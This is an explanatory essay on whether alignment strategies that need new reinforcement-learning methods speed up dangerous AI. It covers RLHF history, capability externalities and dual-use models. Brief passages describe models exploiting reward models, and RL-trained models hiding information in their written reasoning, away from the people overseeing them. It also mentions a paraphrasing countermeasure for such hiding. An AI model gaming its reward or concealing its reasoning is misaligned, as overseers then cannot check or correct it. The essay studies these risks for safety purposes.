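# Alignment strategies that require new reinforcement learning capabilities, and the risks of building them

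## What an alignment strategy can demand of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an AI system by having it try actions, giving it a numerical score, and using an algorithm to adjust it to score higher. AI alignment is the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Many alignment strategies use RL, and most rely on existing methods. Some need a training method, or a whole kind of learning agent, that doesn't exist when the strategy is proposed. Building it would create a more powerful way of training AI, which other developers can use without the safety part. The worry is that the strategy may then bring closer the danger it was supposed to prevent. How serious this worry is depends largely on what the strategy requires.

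### The RL loop

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the loop with a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. The state is the current temperature. The action is to switch the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. At first the policy is close to random and the temperature swings wildly. Updates then make the actions that led to reward more likely, and over many rounds of trial and error the policy settles into a sensible rule, such as "on below 70, otherwise off", without anyone having written it down.

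In symbols, training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected sum of rewards over time:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step $t$, $r$ is the reward, and $\gamma$ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

Many RL algorithms also learn a value function, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow from a given state. Suppose the heater adds one degree per step, the room loses one degree per step with the heater off, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. Under the sensible policy, a room at 68°F yields a reward of 1 at every step, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. A room at 65°F yields no reward for three steps, so its value is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29. Heating a cold room brings no immediate reward, but it moves the room to a state of higher value, so the update can give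 the action credit.

The set-up has two parts that a designer can change independently: the reward function, which computes the score, and the learner, which is everything else (the policy, the value estimate and the algorithm that updates them). If the thermostat is rewarded for keeping the room *outside* the two-degree band, the same learner will produce a device that makes the room too cold or too hot. The online essay *We need a field of Reward Function Design* gives the example of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for board games, which gets better and better at winning when it receives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Swapping the two signs, which changes hardly any code, would make it get better and better at losing. The essay adds that a 300-page RL textbook will probably spend a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and the rest on how to maximise it.

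The two AlphaZeros also show why alignment and capability need separate words. Capability is how well a system can achieve goals, whatever they are, while alignment concerns which goals it pursues. The program that excels at losing may be as capable as the one that excels at winning. A better learning algorithm raises capability under any reward function, and whoever obtains the algorithm can choose the reward. The frontier means the most capable systems and training methods that exist at a given time.

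### Rewards from people and rewards from programs

Language models are first pretrained to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. A model with only this training continues the text it is given and often fails to answer questions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the classic remedy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the standard pipeline, which OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT and later reused to train ChatGPT.

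First, a team of 40 contractors wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict which output people would prefer. Finally, the researchers used RL. The fine-tuned model answered another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and PPO (proximal policy optimization, an RL algorithm from 2017) updated the model towards higher scores. Developers can repeat the comparison and RL stages, collecting fresh comparisons on the improved model.

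The reward model usually rests on a simple formula. If it gives two answers the scores $r_1$ and $r_2$, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}$$

An option that scores one point higher than another has a predicted 73% chance of being chosen over it, and a two-point lead raises that chance to 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions fit the choices people made.

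In terms of the loop, the prompt is the state, the whole answer is the action, and each answer receives a single score. There is normally no next state, because the answer to one prompt does not determine the next prompt. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so optimising too hard against it produces answers that score well without being good. Lambert explains that developers guard against this by subtracting from the score a penalty that grows as the model drifts from its starting point.

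"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (Ouyang et al., 2022) defines alignment fairly modestly. An aligned model, in this sense, acts on the user's intention, which includes explicit instructions and unstated expectations such as truthfulness. The paper concedes that its procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly its labelers and researchers, rather than to any broader notion of human values. Other strategies aim for much more, up to a highly capable agent that cares about human welfare for its own sake.

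RL on verifiable rewards keeps the same training loop but replaces the reward model with a program. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the method under that name, describes a deterministic check that gives a correct answer a fixed reward and any other answer 0. PPO still updates the model. Lambert, who worked on it, recalls that the team first planned to call the rewards "ground truth" rewards. The broader term "verifiable" fits better because a task need not have a single right answer to match against. For example, many different programs can pass the same unit test.

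This change to the reward function alters what RL is for. RLHF mostly shapes style and manner, with a smaller gain in capability, while RL on verifiable rewards makes models better at mathematics and code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, lists three advantages of computing the reward with a program. The program returns the same score every time, takes almost no compute to run, and gives the model fewer flaws to exploit than a learned reward does. But somebody has to be able to write the check. Nobody has a program that can check whether an open-ended reply was helpful, so learned reward models remain in use.

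How far RL can improve a model also depends on what the model learned in pretraining. If the starting model always or never solves a problem, all its attempts receive the same score, so there is no difference in score to learn from. Many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. Lambert reports that RL for reasoning seems to have become viable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards.

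### How much frontier training now depends on RL

RL used to be a small final step in training language models. Lambert now calls it "a load-bearing component of frontier model training", and the few published compute figures are consistent with this. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours of RL for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, about 5% of the 2.8 million it used to pretrain the underlying model. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), in which researchers measured their own full pipeline, reports about 1.4 million GPU-hours of RL, or 17% of total compute excluding offline data generation. The researchers expect that share to grow because long chains of reasoning and tool use make each practice attempt take more compute. Two pipelines from different developers are not enough to establish a trend, and the leading closed laboratories do not publish full details of their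 training.

For those laboratories the evidence is indirect. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence*, from late 2026, puts reasoning models "at the core of AI capability improvements for the last two years". It doesn't mention RL, but reasoning models are typically trained with heavy RL on checkable tasks, or by imitating another model that was. *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, an article in the newsletter ChinaTalk, goes further and attributes the whole gain between releases on one base model, such as Anthropic's Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, to training after pretraining, above all RL. That is a strong claim, since these companies don't disclose their training methods. The article also describes a market that is easier to observe, in which vendors sell laboratories RL environments, such as a working copy of PowerPoint with a grading rubric, where a model can practise making slides.

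According to the essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, AI labs are betting that practice on millions of verifiable tasks across thousands of such environments will teach models to solve problems in general. The essay also gives a reason for doubt. Models have improved more slowly at using ordinary websites than at coding, even though success is easy to check, because a thousand copies of a model can't all practice the same checkout on a live shopping site.

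Whether or not the bet succeeds, it changes the consequences of alignment research, because the industry now has the hardware, environments and staff to use a better RL method as soon as a researcher publishes it.

### From existing methods to agents nobody has built

The least demanding strategies apply existing RL to an existing model, as with InstructGPT. GPT-3 was already available, PPO was five years old, and researchers had been training systems on human preferences since at least 2017. Ouyang and his colleagues mostly added data and a reward model. RLHF may still have sped up AI development by making AI more useful, but any such effect is in the past, so one can look for evidence of it.

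A more demanding strategy needs a new training method for a frontier model. One such method, proposed in the comments on *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, an online post from the end of 2024, is to periodically paraphrase a reasoning model's written reasoning during training so that it cannot hide information in the wording. The evidence for this kind of strategy is weaker, since tests on small models may not carry over to large ones. A method that makes a frontier model's reasoning safer may also make it better, which would give developers with no interest in safety a reason to adopt it.

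In the comments under that post, its author and a commenter disagree even about which comparison to make. The author considers pure language models relatively safe, because they learn to imitate human text and so training puts little pressure on them to surpass human ability. The author also accepts RLHF as long as it does not dramatically raise capability, but objects to "open-ended RL", which rewards a model for solving hard problems, encourages planning ahead, and gives the model no reason to write down its true reasoning. The commenter replies that, for any *given* level of capability, a weaker text generator with RL-trained reasoning that people can read is better than a stronger generator that does everything internally. The author answers that comparing at a fixed level of capability is a mistake, since the first priority is to stay below a dangerous level. The commenter grants that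 applying RL to a particular model probably makes that model riskier.

The author and the commenter each have a point, because they are comparing different things. The commenter's comparison is the relevant one if AI would have reached the level in question without the new method, and the author's is if the method is what gets it there. No experiment on the model itself can settle which is the case.

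The most demanding strategies concern a kind of agent that does not yet exist. *We need a field of Reward Function Design* proposes to look for a reward function that would make a future brain-like RL agent care intrinsically about people, partly by studying the innate drives of the human brain. The essay calls for this work as contingency planning and does not ask anyone to build the agent; it argues that others are already trying to build one. But nobody can test the reward function on such an agent until somebody has built the learner, and that learner will run just as well on any other reward function. The essay predicts that a powerful agent with the wrong reward function would end up indifferent to whether people live or die.

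There is not yet an agent of this kind to measure, so its capability, its safety and the date at which somebody else would have built it are all guesses. The need for it is also disputed. The essay argues that a person learns to drive in about a week, while self-driving cars took experts 15 years and billions of dollars, which suggests that current methods lack something the brain has. One commenter objects that learner drivers already have years of experience of the world, and that roads were designed for people. If the laboratories are right that ever more RL on language models leads to general intelligence, the powerful RL agent may be developed from today's models rather than invented separately.

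Which methods count as new also changes over time. RL on verifiable rewards got its name in late 2024 and was ordinary practice by 2026, so a strategy that needed it would have required a new method in 2024 but would not now. Waiting can therefore reduce what a strategy demands, even if alignment researchers build nothing themselves.

Whether a strategy that needs new RL capabilities is worth pursuing depends on three questions. Does building the new method make dangerous AI arrive sooner? Can researchers study an AI's values separately from its competence, as the split between reward function and learner suggests? And can a training procedure use whatever learner already exists as a replaceable part, so that nobody has to build a stronger one for the sake of safety?

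## The argument that capability work done for safety is dangerous

A capability externality is an increase in AI capability that comes as a side effect of safety work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) explains the idea with three models. Model A is the starting point. Model B beats A on a safety measure and matches it on general capability. Model C beats A on both. B and C can look equally good on the safety measure, but C is also more intelligent. Intelligence can make a system more careful or more dangerous, so it is unclear whether C is safer overall.

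Safety research can easily increase general capability by accident. For example, a model can become more truthful by getting more facts right, by better estimating how likely it is to be right, or by lying less. Getting more facts right is an increase in general capability, so Hendrycks and Mazeika advise safety researchers to work on the other two.

Differential progress means speeding up developments that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. The idea generalises "differential technological development", a term that *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (Nielsen, 2024) traces to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. According to the EA Forum's *Differential progress*, Bostrom offered it as an alternative to slowing technology as a whole. For AI, the aim is to have safety measures ready before dangerous AI arrives. A project that speeds up both safety and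 dangerous AI can still be good if it speeds up safety enough, though people disagree about how much is enough.

### Three meanings of "dual-use"

People often call research with capability externalities "dual-use", but the term has at least three meanings. Charlie Steiner, an alignment researcher, distinguishes them in a 2023 essay, *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research*.

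Outside AI alignment, a dual-use technology is one that can be used for good or harm, as nuclear technology can produce electricity or bombs. Alignment methods can also be dual-use in this sense, because a method that makes a model obedient also makes it obey people with bad intentions. *Position* (2026) warns that the alignment community is unintentionally building tools for censors, and *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends that every technical alignment paper include a short assessment of how malicious people might use its method. Neither paper concludes that alignment research should stop.

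Many people in AI alignment use "dual-use" for anything that advances both alignment and capability, as model C does. Steiner prefers a third meaning, in which a technology is dual-use if it is an important prerequisite of both good and bad *later* technologies. He explains this with a game.

The board is a tree of technologies, like those in strategy video games. Players start at the left and unlock new technologies through research, which goes faster where they have strong prerequisites. Some technologies are forms of superintelligent AI, colored yellow if they are good for humanity and red if they are disastrous. As soon as one of these becomes available, the hastiest researchers start to build it. Players win if humanity unlocks a yellow one before a red one.

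The other players make this difficult. Some want to unlock as much as possible out of curiosity, some want profit, and some rush towards the nearest superintelligence, whatever its colour. Others share the player's goal but are hard to coordinate with. Steiner advises a strong player to take the shortest path to yellow that doesn't pass too close to red, and a weak player to work out where the field is heading and do research that will favour yellow once it gets there.

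Steiner calls a technology good if getting it for free would raise the chance of winning, given the state of the game and what the other players will do. The same RL algorithm could therefore be harmful in one year and useful in another. Its value depends on what people can build next, so a model's benchmark scores on the day of publication don't settle the matter. The obvious weakness is that nobody has the map. Steiner accepts this and treats the game as an aid to imagination.

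### The four premises

A better RL learner looks like a technology with lines to both colours. The argument against building one for the sake of safety has four premises:

1. The strategy needs a better learner than anyone has.
2. The learner works without the safety part.
3. Other developers will use it without the safety part.
4. This brings dangerous AI forward by more than it brings safety forward.

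If all four hold, the strategy does harm even if its safety part would have worked perfectly.

Hendrycks and Mazeika give a good reason to doubt some researchers' claim that they must advance capabilities to study long-term safety problems. They argue that plenty of neglected safety problems can be worked on already, while capability research is far from neglected. Safety researchers can let others build the stronger systems and study those when they arrive. This is a reason for alignment researchers not to build the learner, but it also shows that a strategy can depend on a future learner without adding to the danger, as the proposal to design reward functions for brain-like agents does. The objection to waiting is that researchers may have very little time to work if nobody can test the safety part before the learner exists and others put the learner to dangerous use soon afterwards.

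The second premise assumes that the learner can be separated from the safety part, which many people doubt. *Alignment and capabilities* points out that if alignment means doing what the user intends, a chess program that wins more often is both more capable and more aligned, since its user intends it to win. It adds that debate, a safety method that OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, also made a system more accurate at classifying images. The capabilities that alignment needs most may also be hard to advance on their own. *Differential acceleration of alignment relevant capabilities* considers making AI better at conceptual reasoning so that it can help with safety, and raises the objection that whatever holds alignment back tends to hold capability back too.

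Steiner agrees that alignment is a type of capability and finds this somewhat reassuring, because a motivation system clever enough to make a bad AI feasible can presumably also go into a good one. He calls this inherent dual use, meaning that other people want the research for the same thing it does for alignment. His main example is RLHF. Instrumental dual use is more worrying. It occurs when an alignment researcher needs some component, such as robustness to unusual inputs, and somebody else uses it without the rest of the plan.

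A new RL learner is a case of instrumental dual use because it works equally well with any reward function. Doubt about whether safety and capability work can be separated is therefore a strong objection when the safety method is itself the useful product, but a weak one when the strategy requires a general-purpose learner.

Developers have a commercial reason to include the safety part, since they want products that do as they are told, and an agent that doesn't care whether its users live is a poor product. Even so, *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) gives three reasons to expect companies to underinvest in reducing large-scale risks. Competition pushes them to spend on whatever gives them an edge. An improvement in usefulness is easy to see and measure, but a drop in the risk of catastrophe is not. And a company may keep much of the profit from a powerful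 system while bearing only a small part of the harm from a disaster.

A company might also take just enough of the safety part to make the system worth selling. Guest and colleagues call the result a "dangerous valley", where the system is safe enough for the developer to gain from deploying it but not safe enough for society to gain. The premise therefore requires only that developers have a lower standard of safety than the strategy aimed for, not that they are reckless. Keeping the learner secret would weaken the premise for as long as the secret lasted.

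The fourth premise compares two amounts of time, and most of the disagreement is about their size.

### How big is the crowd?

The acceleration may be too small to matter, because so many people already work on making AI more capable that a few alignment researchers who help by accident may add little. Guest and colleagues write that it might be surprising if incidental insights were a major effect of alignment work, given how many people are looking for such insights on purpose.

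Steiner replies that the relevant crowd is much smaller than the total number of AI workers. He starts with 300,000 AI workers and 300 alignment researchers, a ratio of 1,000 to 1, but those workers are spread over many topics. ICML 2022, a major machine learning conference, had only about 50 papers on robustness in deep learning, so one good paper adds about a fiftieth to the sub-field. Most of those papers were about present-day applications, whereas an alignment researcher picks the kind of robustness that matters for superintelligent AI, the kind that also helps people build it. Steiner concludes that the effective crowd is about 10.

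Very little of this is measured. He adds "or whatever" to both headcounts. The figure of 50 is a rough count for one topic at one conference in one year, and it leaves out companies' unpublished work. He calls the final 10 a "guesstimate". Getting from 50 to 10 assumes that about one in five robustness papers is as relevant to superintelligence as the alignment researcher's own, and he offers no count to support that.

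Speeding up a sub-field also does not necessarily bring dangerous AI forward by the same amount. Suppose one paper supplies a tenth of the relevant work done on robustness in a year, or about five weeks of progress. It brings superintelligence forward by five weeks only if robustness is the sole obstacle. If another obstacle takes longer to clear, the paper may not change the date at all.

The direction of the correction still holds. Comparing one researcher with the whole industry understates that researcher's influence, because most of the industry is working on something else. The size of the understatement depends on the project. The leading laboratories are betting on RL on verifiable rewards, so far more than 10 people must be working on it in 2026, and a small improvement there would probably make little difference. Far fewer people are working on a brain-like RL agent. Such a project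 is less likely to succeed, but if it does, somebody else is also less likely to have had the same idea a few months later. Steiner worries less about alignment research that makes existing products 5% better than about research that unlocks entirely new capabilities.

Guest and colleagues also describe several routes to acceleration other than research papers. Alignment can make a product more useful, and the developer can spend the extra revenue on training the next model. A more useful model can also help its developer do AI research. Capability researchers can describe their work as alignment to get alignment funding. Even warnings about how powerful AI could become may persuade somebody to build it. *What just happened?* claims that alignment researchers played a major role in advancing the frontier over the past decade, but this depends largely on the effect of RLHF, which is disputed.

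### Work that has to be done in sequence

Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, argues in *A note about differential technological development* (2022) that a project that speeds up dangerous AI is usually a bad trade, even if it speeds up safety research by more. His reason is that some safety research is harder to speed up than the rest.

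He imagines that aligning a general AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces that people work on in parallel. The remaining 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 years however many people join, because each step within a piece depends on the one before. The four pieces can run at the same time, so the whole job takes at least 25 years.

Now suppose that general AI is 26 years away, which leaves one year to spare. A project completes all 900 person-years of the parallel work, but brings general AI forward by two years. That leaves only 24 years for the work that takes 25, so the safety work is not finished in time.

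Soares's clearest example of sequential work is building a theory of minds and optimisation, where researchers first need the right concepts. Observing how present models behave is more parallel, since thousands of people can do it at once. He thinks people who claim two units of alignment progress for every unit of capability progress are mostly speeding up parallel work, while using up the time that sequential work needs.

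The comments under his note contain several good objections. One is that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, which are unusually sequential, while engineering speeds up a great deal when a country assigns many people to it, as in wartime. The reply is that alignment has not yet become a well-specified engineering problem, and that a huge number of engineers can help only once somebody finds a workable framework.

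Another commenter applies the same model to building dangerous AI, arguing that this work must also have sequential and parallel parts. A project that advances only the parallel part may not make dangerous AI arrive much sooner. This argument is fair, and it could justify a good deal of routine work. It is a weaker defense of a strategy that requires a new kind of learner, because inventing a training method is the sort of step that other people's work may have to wait for.

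A third objection is that researchers might not need a complete theory. They might get by with a "craft" of alignment that works on current AI, use that AI to help align the next generation, and so stay ahead. The commenter who suggests this calls it "alignment escape velocity", and expects it to work only if progress is gradual and developers refrain from building systems they can't yet align. Faster capability research makes it harder to stay ahead. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), if AI develops twice as fast, each generation is available for safety research for only half as long before the next one replaces it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) says that AI may speed up safety research less than capability research, because progress on safety is harder to measure.

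Better tools could also shorten the sequential work. In an older exchange about economic growth, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued that slower growth would be good for safety because safety work depends more than capability work on insights that build on one another. *Economic growth and parallelization of work* replies that growth makes each person more productive, so one researcher can do in sequence what would otherwise have taken several people who each had to start afresh. A powerful new AI tool might likewise let alignment researchers finish 25 years of sequential work in 15. But the essay allows that progress could speed up some activities without speeding up people's ability to think and prepare, in which case the sequential work would gain little.

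Nobody knows how long the longest chain of safety research is, or whether four such chains exist. Soares offers his numbers as a simplified illustration, and one commenter asks him to say how large the harm is, since effects on the attitudes of AI developers may matter more than effects on timing. The model is still useful because people often overlook that a project can save a thousand person-years of research without saving any calendar time, if none of those years lay on the longest chain.

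### Judging work by a ratio

*Dual-Useness is a Ratio* proposes judging everyday alignment techniques by dividing the safety they gain by the acceleration they cause, instead of giving a crude yes or no. Nearly all of these techniques do both. On this view, RLHF is both an alignment and a capability technique, and the objection to it is that it causes too much acceleration for the alignment it delivers. It helps a lot with the kind of alignment a company needs to sell a model, but not much with the kind that would stop a superintelligence from killing everyone.

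A ratio above one sounds like a pass. Gooen and Shovelain, in *FAI Research Constraints and AGI Side Effects*, showed in 2015 why it may not be. Let $F$ be the research still needed for safe AI and $G$ the research still needed for dangerous AI, in comparable units. A project that contributes $f$ to the first and $g$ to the second leaves $F - f$ and $G - g$ to do. Safety's remaining share of the work gets lighter, relative to the other side's, only if

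$$\frac{F-f}{G-g} < \frac{F}{G}, \qquad\text{which is the same as}\qquad \frac{f}{g} > \frac{F}{G}.$$

A project therefore helps only if its ratio of safety research to capability research exceeds the ratio of the work remaining for safe AI to the work remaining for dangerous AI. If safe AI needs 2,000 more units of work and dangerous AI needs 200, a project has to produce more than 10 units of safety research for each unit of capability research. Gooen and Shovelain give the made-up examples of a rat brain simulation with a ratio of 6, which is too low, and a mathematics paper with a ratio of 11, which is just high enough. If dangerous AI were only 20 units away, the required ratio would be 100, and even a paper with a ratio of 20 would make matters worse.

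Their model assumes that the outcome depends entirely on which side finishes first. It gives no values for its inputs, which they leave for later research to estimate. A comment under their post applies directly to strategies that need new RL. The commenter imagines that researchers reduce the problem of safe AI to a reinforcement learning problem, so that they only need to build a good enough learner. Capability research then counts as progress towards both safe and dangerous AI. If the strategy needs a learner at least as strong as the one that makes dangerous AI possible, dangerous AI becomes possible first, or at best at the same time. The commenter concludes that researchers would have to develop the learner in secret and use it quickly. A co-author replies that such secrets would be the most dangerous of all time, and doubts that anybody could keep them for more than about 20 years.

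Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, derives a similar result for funding. In his model, AI companies pay a fee into an alignment fund. Part of the money speeds up safety research, and the rest leaks into faster capability growth. If the share that leaks exceeds a critical level, each extra payment makes the race worse, so expanding the research programme can't offset the leakage. Below that level, a bigger fund helps. This result follows from the model's assumptions and isn't evidence about how much real alignment funding leaks.

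Using a ratio of safety to general capability requires measuring both. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend testing every new method on a safety measure and on standard measures of general capability, such as accuracy at recognising images or reward in Atari games. This is practical for some work, such as detecting anomalies (inputs unlike anything in the training data). Anomaly detection tends to improve as image models become more accurate, but Hendrycks and Mazeika show that researchers can also improve it without raising accuracy. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that it is difficult to predict which safety benchmarks just track general capability, and recommends that every new benchmark be published with its measured correlation with general capability.

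A new RL learner does badly almost by definition on a test that compares safety gains with capability gains. A better learner is one that earns higher reward, in Atari games for example, and it improves safety only later, when somebody adds the right reward function. Until then, its ratio of safety to capability gains is near zero. Its defenders have to count safety benefits that don't exist yet, and those are the easiest to exaggerate.

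*The Expertise Problem* (2022), a paper on learning rewards from people with specialised knowledge, for example, includes a completed questionnaire on safety and capabilities. One question asks how the work improves safety more than capability. The paper expresses only a hope that better RLHF will help with tasks that are hard to specify, such as alignment research, and calls the outcome uncertain. In response to a question about possible harm, it says that better reward models may make leading systems more capable and hasten existential risk. These answers are honest, but they don't give a ratio of safety benefit to capability benefit. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* predicts that most people in this position will look for a project with a good ratio, fail to find one, and settle for one just good enough to defend to their friends.

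### A toy calculation

As a hypothetical example, suppose dangerous AI will arrive in 8 years and safety research will take 10, which makes the research 2 years late. A project to build a new RL method is expected to shorten safety research by 1.5 years but also bring dangerous AI forward by 0.3 years. Safety research would then take 8.5 years and dangerous AI would arrive in 7.7, so the research would be 0.8 years late.

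If other developers adopt the RL method without the safety part, and dangerous AI comes 2 years sooner instead of 0.3, safety work still takes 8.5 years, but only 6 are available. The gap grows to 2.5 years, which is worse than doing nothing. The table adds two variations.

| Assumption | Safety needs (years) | Dangerous AI arrives in (years) | Gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No project | 10 | 8 | 2 |
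| Project goes as planned | 8.5 | 7.7 | 0.8 |
| Others adopt only the RL part | 8.5 | 6 | 2.5 |
| Others adopt it, but would have had it half a year later anyway | 8.5 | 7.5 | 1 |
| Project goes as planned, but saves only parallel work | 10 | 7.7 | 2.3 |

The project's safety benefit is 1.5 years in both the good case and the bad one. The cases differ in how far other people's use of the RL method brings dangerous AI forward. The project breaks even if dangerous AI arrives exactly 1.5 years sooner. If the only possibilities are 0.3 and 2 years sooner, the project helps on average as long as the chance of the bad case is under about 70%.

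The last two rows show why the crowd and the order of research matter so much. In the second-to-last row, somebody else would have invented the method half a year later, so the project can hardly bring dangerous AI forward by more than half a year, however eagerly others adopt it. This is the crowd objection, and here it is enough to make the project worthwhile. In the last row nobody misuses anything, but the project speeds up work that was not on the longest chain. Safety still needs its full 10 years, so losing even 0.3 years makes things worse.

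In every row safety is still late, so the project can't succeed without help, such as a pause. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models the last stretch before AI surpasses human scientists, treats a pause as a halt to capability research while safety research continues, so each year of pause closes a year of the gap. With a one-year pause, doing nothing is certain to fail, but the project succeeds if others don't adopt only its RL part, so it is worth trying even if adoption is likely. With a 2.2-year pause, doing nothing succeeds and the project can only make things worse, because adoption would leave a gap of 2.5 years.

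## Human feedback and step-by-step supervision as test cases

Two widely used methods serve as test cases for parts of this argument. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) began largely as safety research and was later used to train ChatGPT. Process supervision, which rewards each step of a solution and not only the final answer, also had a safety rationale, and its best-known results are in mathematics. People disagree about how much the work on each method sped up AI, and about whether somebody else would soon have done it anyway.

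### How RLHF began

In 2017, RL with neural networks worked well where a program could compute the score, as in Atari games. It was much less useful for teaching a robot to scramble an egg, because nobody knows how to write that reward function. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) had people supply the reward instead. A person watched two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network learned to predict these choices, using the formula that chatbot reward models use now. A standard RL algorithm trained the agent to get high scores from this network.

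The agent kept practising while the comparisons came in, so people were always judging its recent behaviour. When the researchers instead collected every comparison at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to endless rallies.

On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons were enough for agents to do nearly as well as agents trained on the true score. Atari games were harder. With 5,500 comparisons per game, agents improved on most of the seven games but never cleared the first level of Qbert. On the driving game Enduro, they beat agents trained on the true score with the same kind of algorithm, because people gave credit for any progress towards overtaking. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no reward function, from 900 comparisons that took less than an hour to collect. Across the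 experiments, people judged under 1% of the agents' behaviour. A typical Atari run cost about $25 in computing and $36 in labour at the US minimum wage.

Christiano and colleagues openly state two motives. One is the worry that an RL system's objective may not match what people want. The other is that removing the need for a hand-written reward would, they write, greatly expand what deep RL can do. They used two existing RL algorithms and barely changed the settings. Learning from comparisons was also an existing idea, which they trace through a line of papers going back to 2011. They describe their contribution as scaling it up to deep RL and much more complex behaviour.

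### InstructGPT and the alignment tax

Five years later, InstructGPT applied the same idea to GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues found that labelers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, labelers preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. On tasks where the answer should use only the text provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT also produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs when told to be respectful. When told to be toxic, however, it was much more toxic than GPT-3, as one would expect of a model trained to follow instructions.

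The RL run for the largest model used 60 petaflop/s-days of compute (a petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a thousand trillion operations per second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that RLHF did more for helpfulness than a hundredfold increase in model size, and that for their customers' tasks, investing more in alignment was more cost-effective than training larger models. This is a good argument for alignment research, but also for using RLHF to improve commercial products.

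RLHF did have a cost. After the RL stage, the model did worse than GPT-3 on two reading-comprehension benchmarks (SQuAD and DROP), on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible continuation of a passage, and on translation from French to English. Losses of this kind are called an alignment tax. More broadly, the term covers any extra cost of making a model aligned. The researchers reduced the tax by adding a term to the training objective:

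$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y\mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pretraining text}}\left[\log \pi(x)\right]$$

The first term is the reward model's score for answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The second is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The third, which is new, pushes the model to keep giving high probability to ordinary pretraining text, to preserve its earlier abilities. With this term, InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag and still scored lower on the other three benchmarks, but by less than before. Increasing the drift penalty $\beta$ instead worked worse, because it sharply lowered the reward and scores on DROP and SQuAD never fully recovered.

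Ouyang and colleagues wanted a low alignment tax because companies will otherwise be tempted to use a more capable but less aligned model. That is reasonable, but by their standard a safety method succeeds when it reduces a model's capabilities as little as possible, and such a method is also likely to make money.

RLHF mostly brought out abilities that GPT-3 already had. GPT-3 could already answer a sample question about computer code, for instance, but only about half the time. People's preference for a small model's answers does not mean that it is better at mathematics than a model 100 times its size, and several benchmark scores fell. So any large capability externality came mostly through the revenue from a more useful product.

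### Christiano's defence

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, later ran the OpenAI team that applied RLHF to language models. He defends that work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

Christiano mainly argues that harder safety methods build on RLHF. In debate, two AI systems argue and a person judges, and in recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people evaluate another AI's work. Both need a model that can learn from a small amount of expensive judgement. Christiano recalls that before 2017, most researchers he spoke to thought this was impractical, so they took little interest in what might go wrong once it worked. He also thinks that people learn more about failures by building and studying a system than by arguing about it, and that an alignment community that avoided anything useful would have no engineering experience when it needed some.

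He adds that others would have developed RLHF anyway. In 2023 he thought RLHF still wasn't very important to AI companies' income, because training on good examples worked nearly as well, and that companies would have adopted it when it became important. In the comments he says John Schulman, whose team he believes built ChatGPT, was focused on RL and would have done "this or something else equally good".

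Finally, avoiding RLHF would have led people to underestimate what language models could do, and spending and capability would then have risen faster once they noticed. Christiano prefers to reach dangerous AI when training runs already cost $10 billion rather than $1 billion, because spending then has less room to rise quickly. He also expects most of the useful safety work to happen on systems that are close to being dangerous, so an early delay helps little. He estimates that these effects cancel most, but not all, of the benefit of slowing down by avoiding RLHF.

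The first two arguments are in tension. If others would have built RLHF by the time it mattered, then building it early sped up AI only a little, but it also helped safety only a little, because either effect was just a head start. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, recalls in the comments that people working on RLHF used to make a different case to him. They thought the work might well not happen without them, and they denied that it would remove an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano answers that he always expected somebody to do it, and that doing it early lets researchers start on the next thing.

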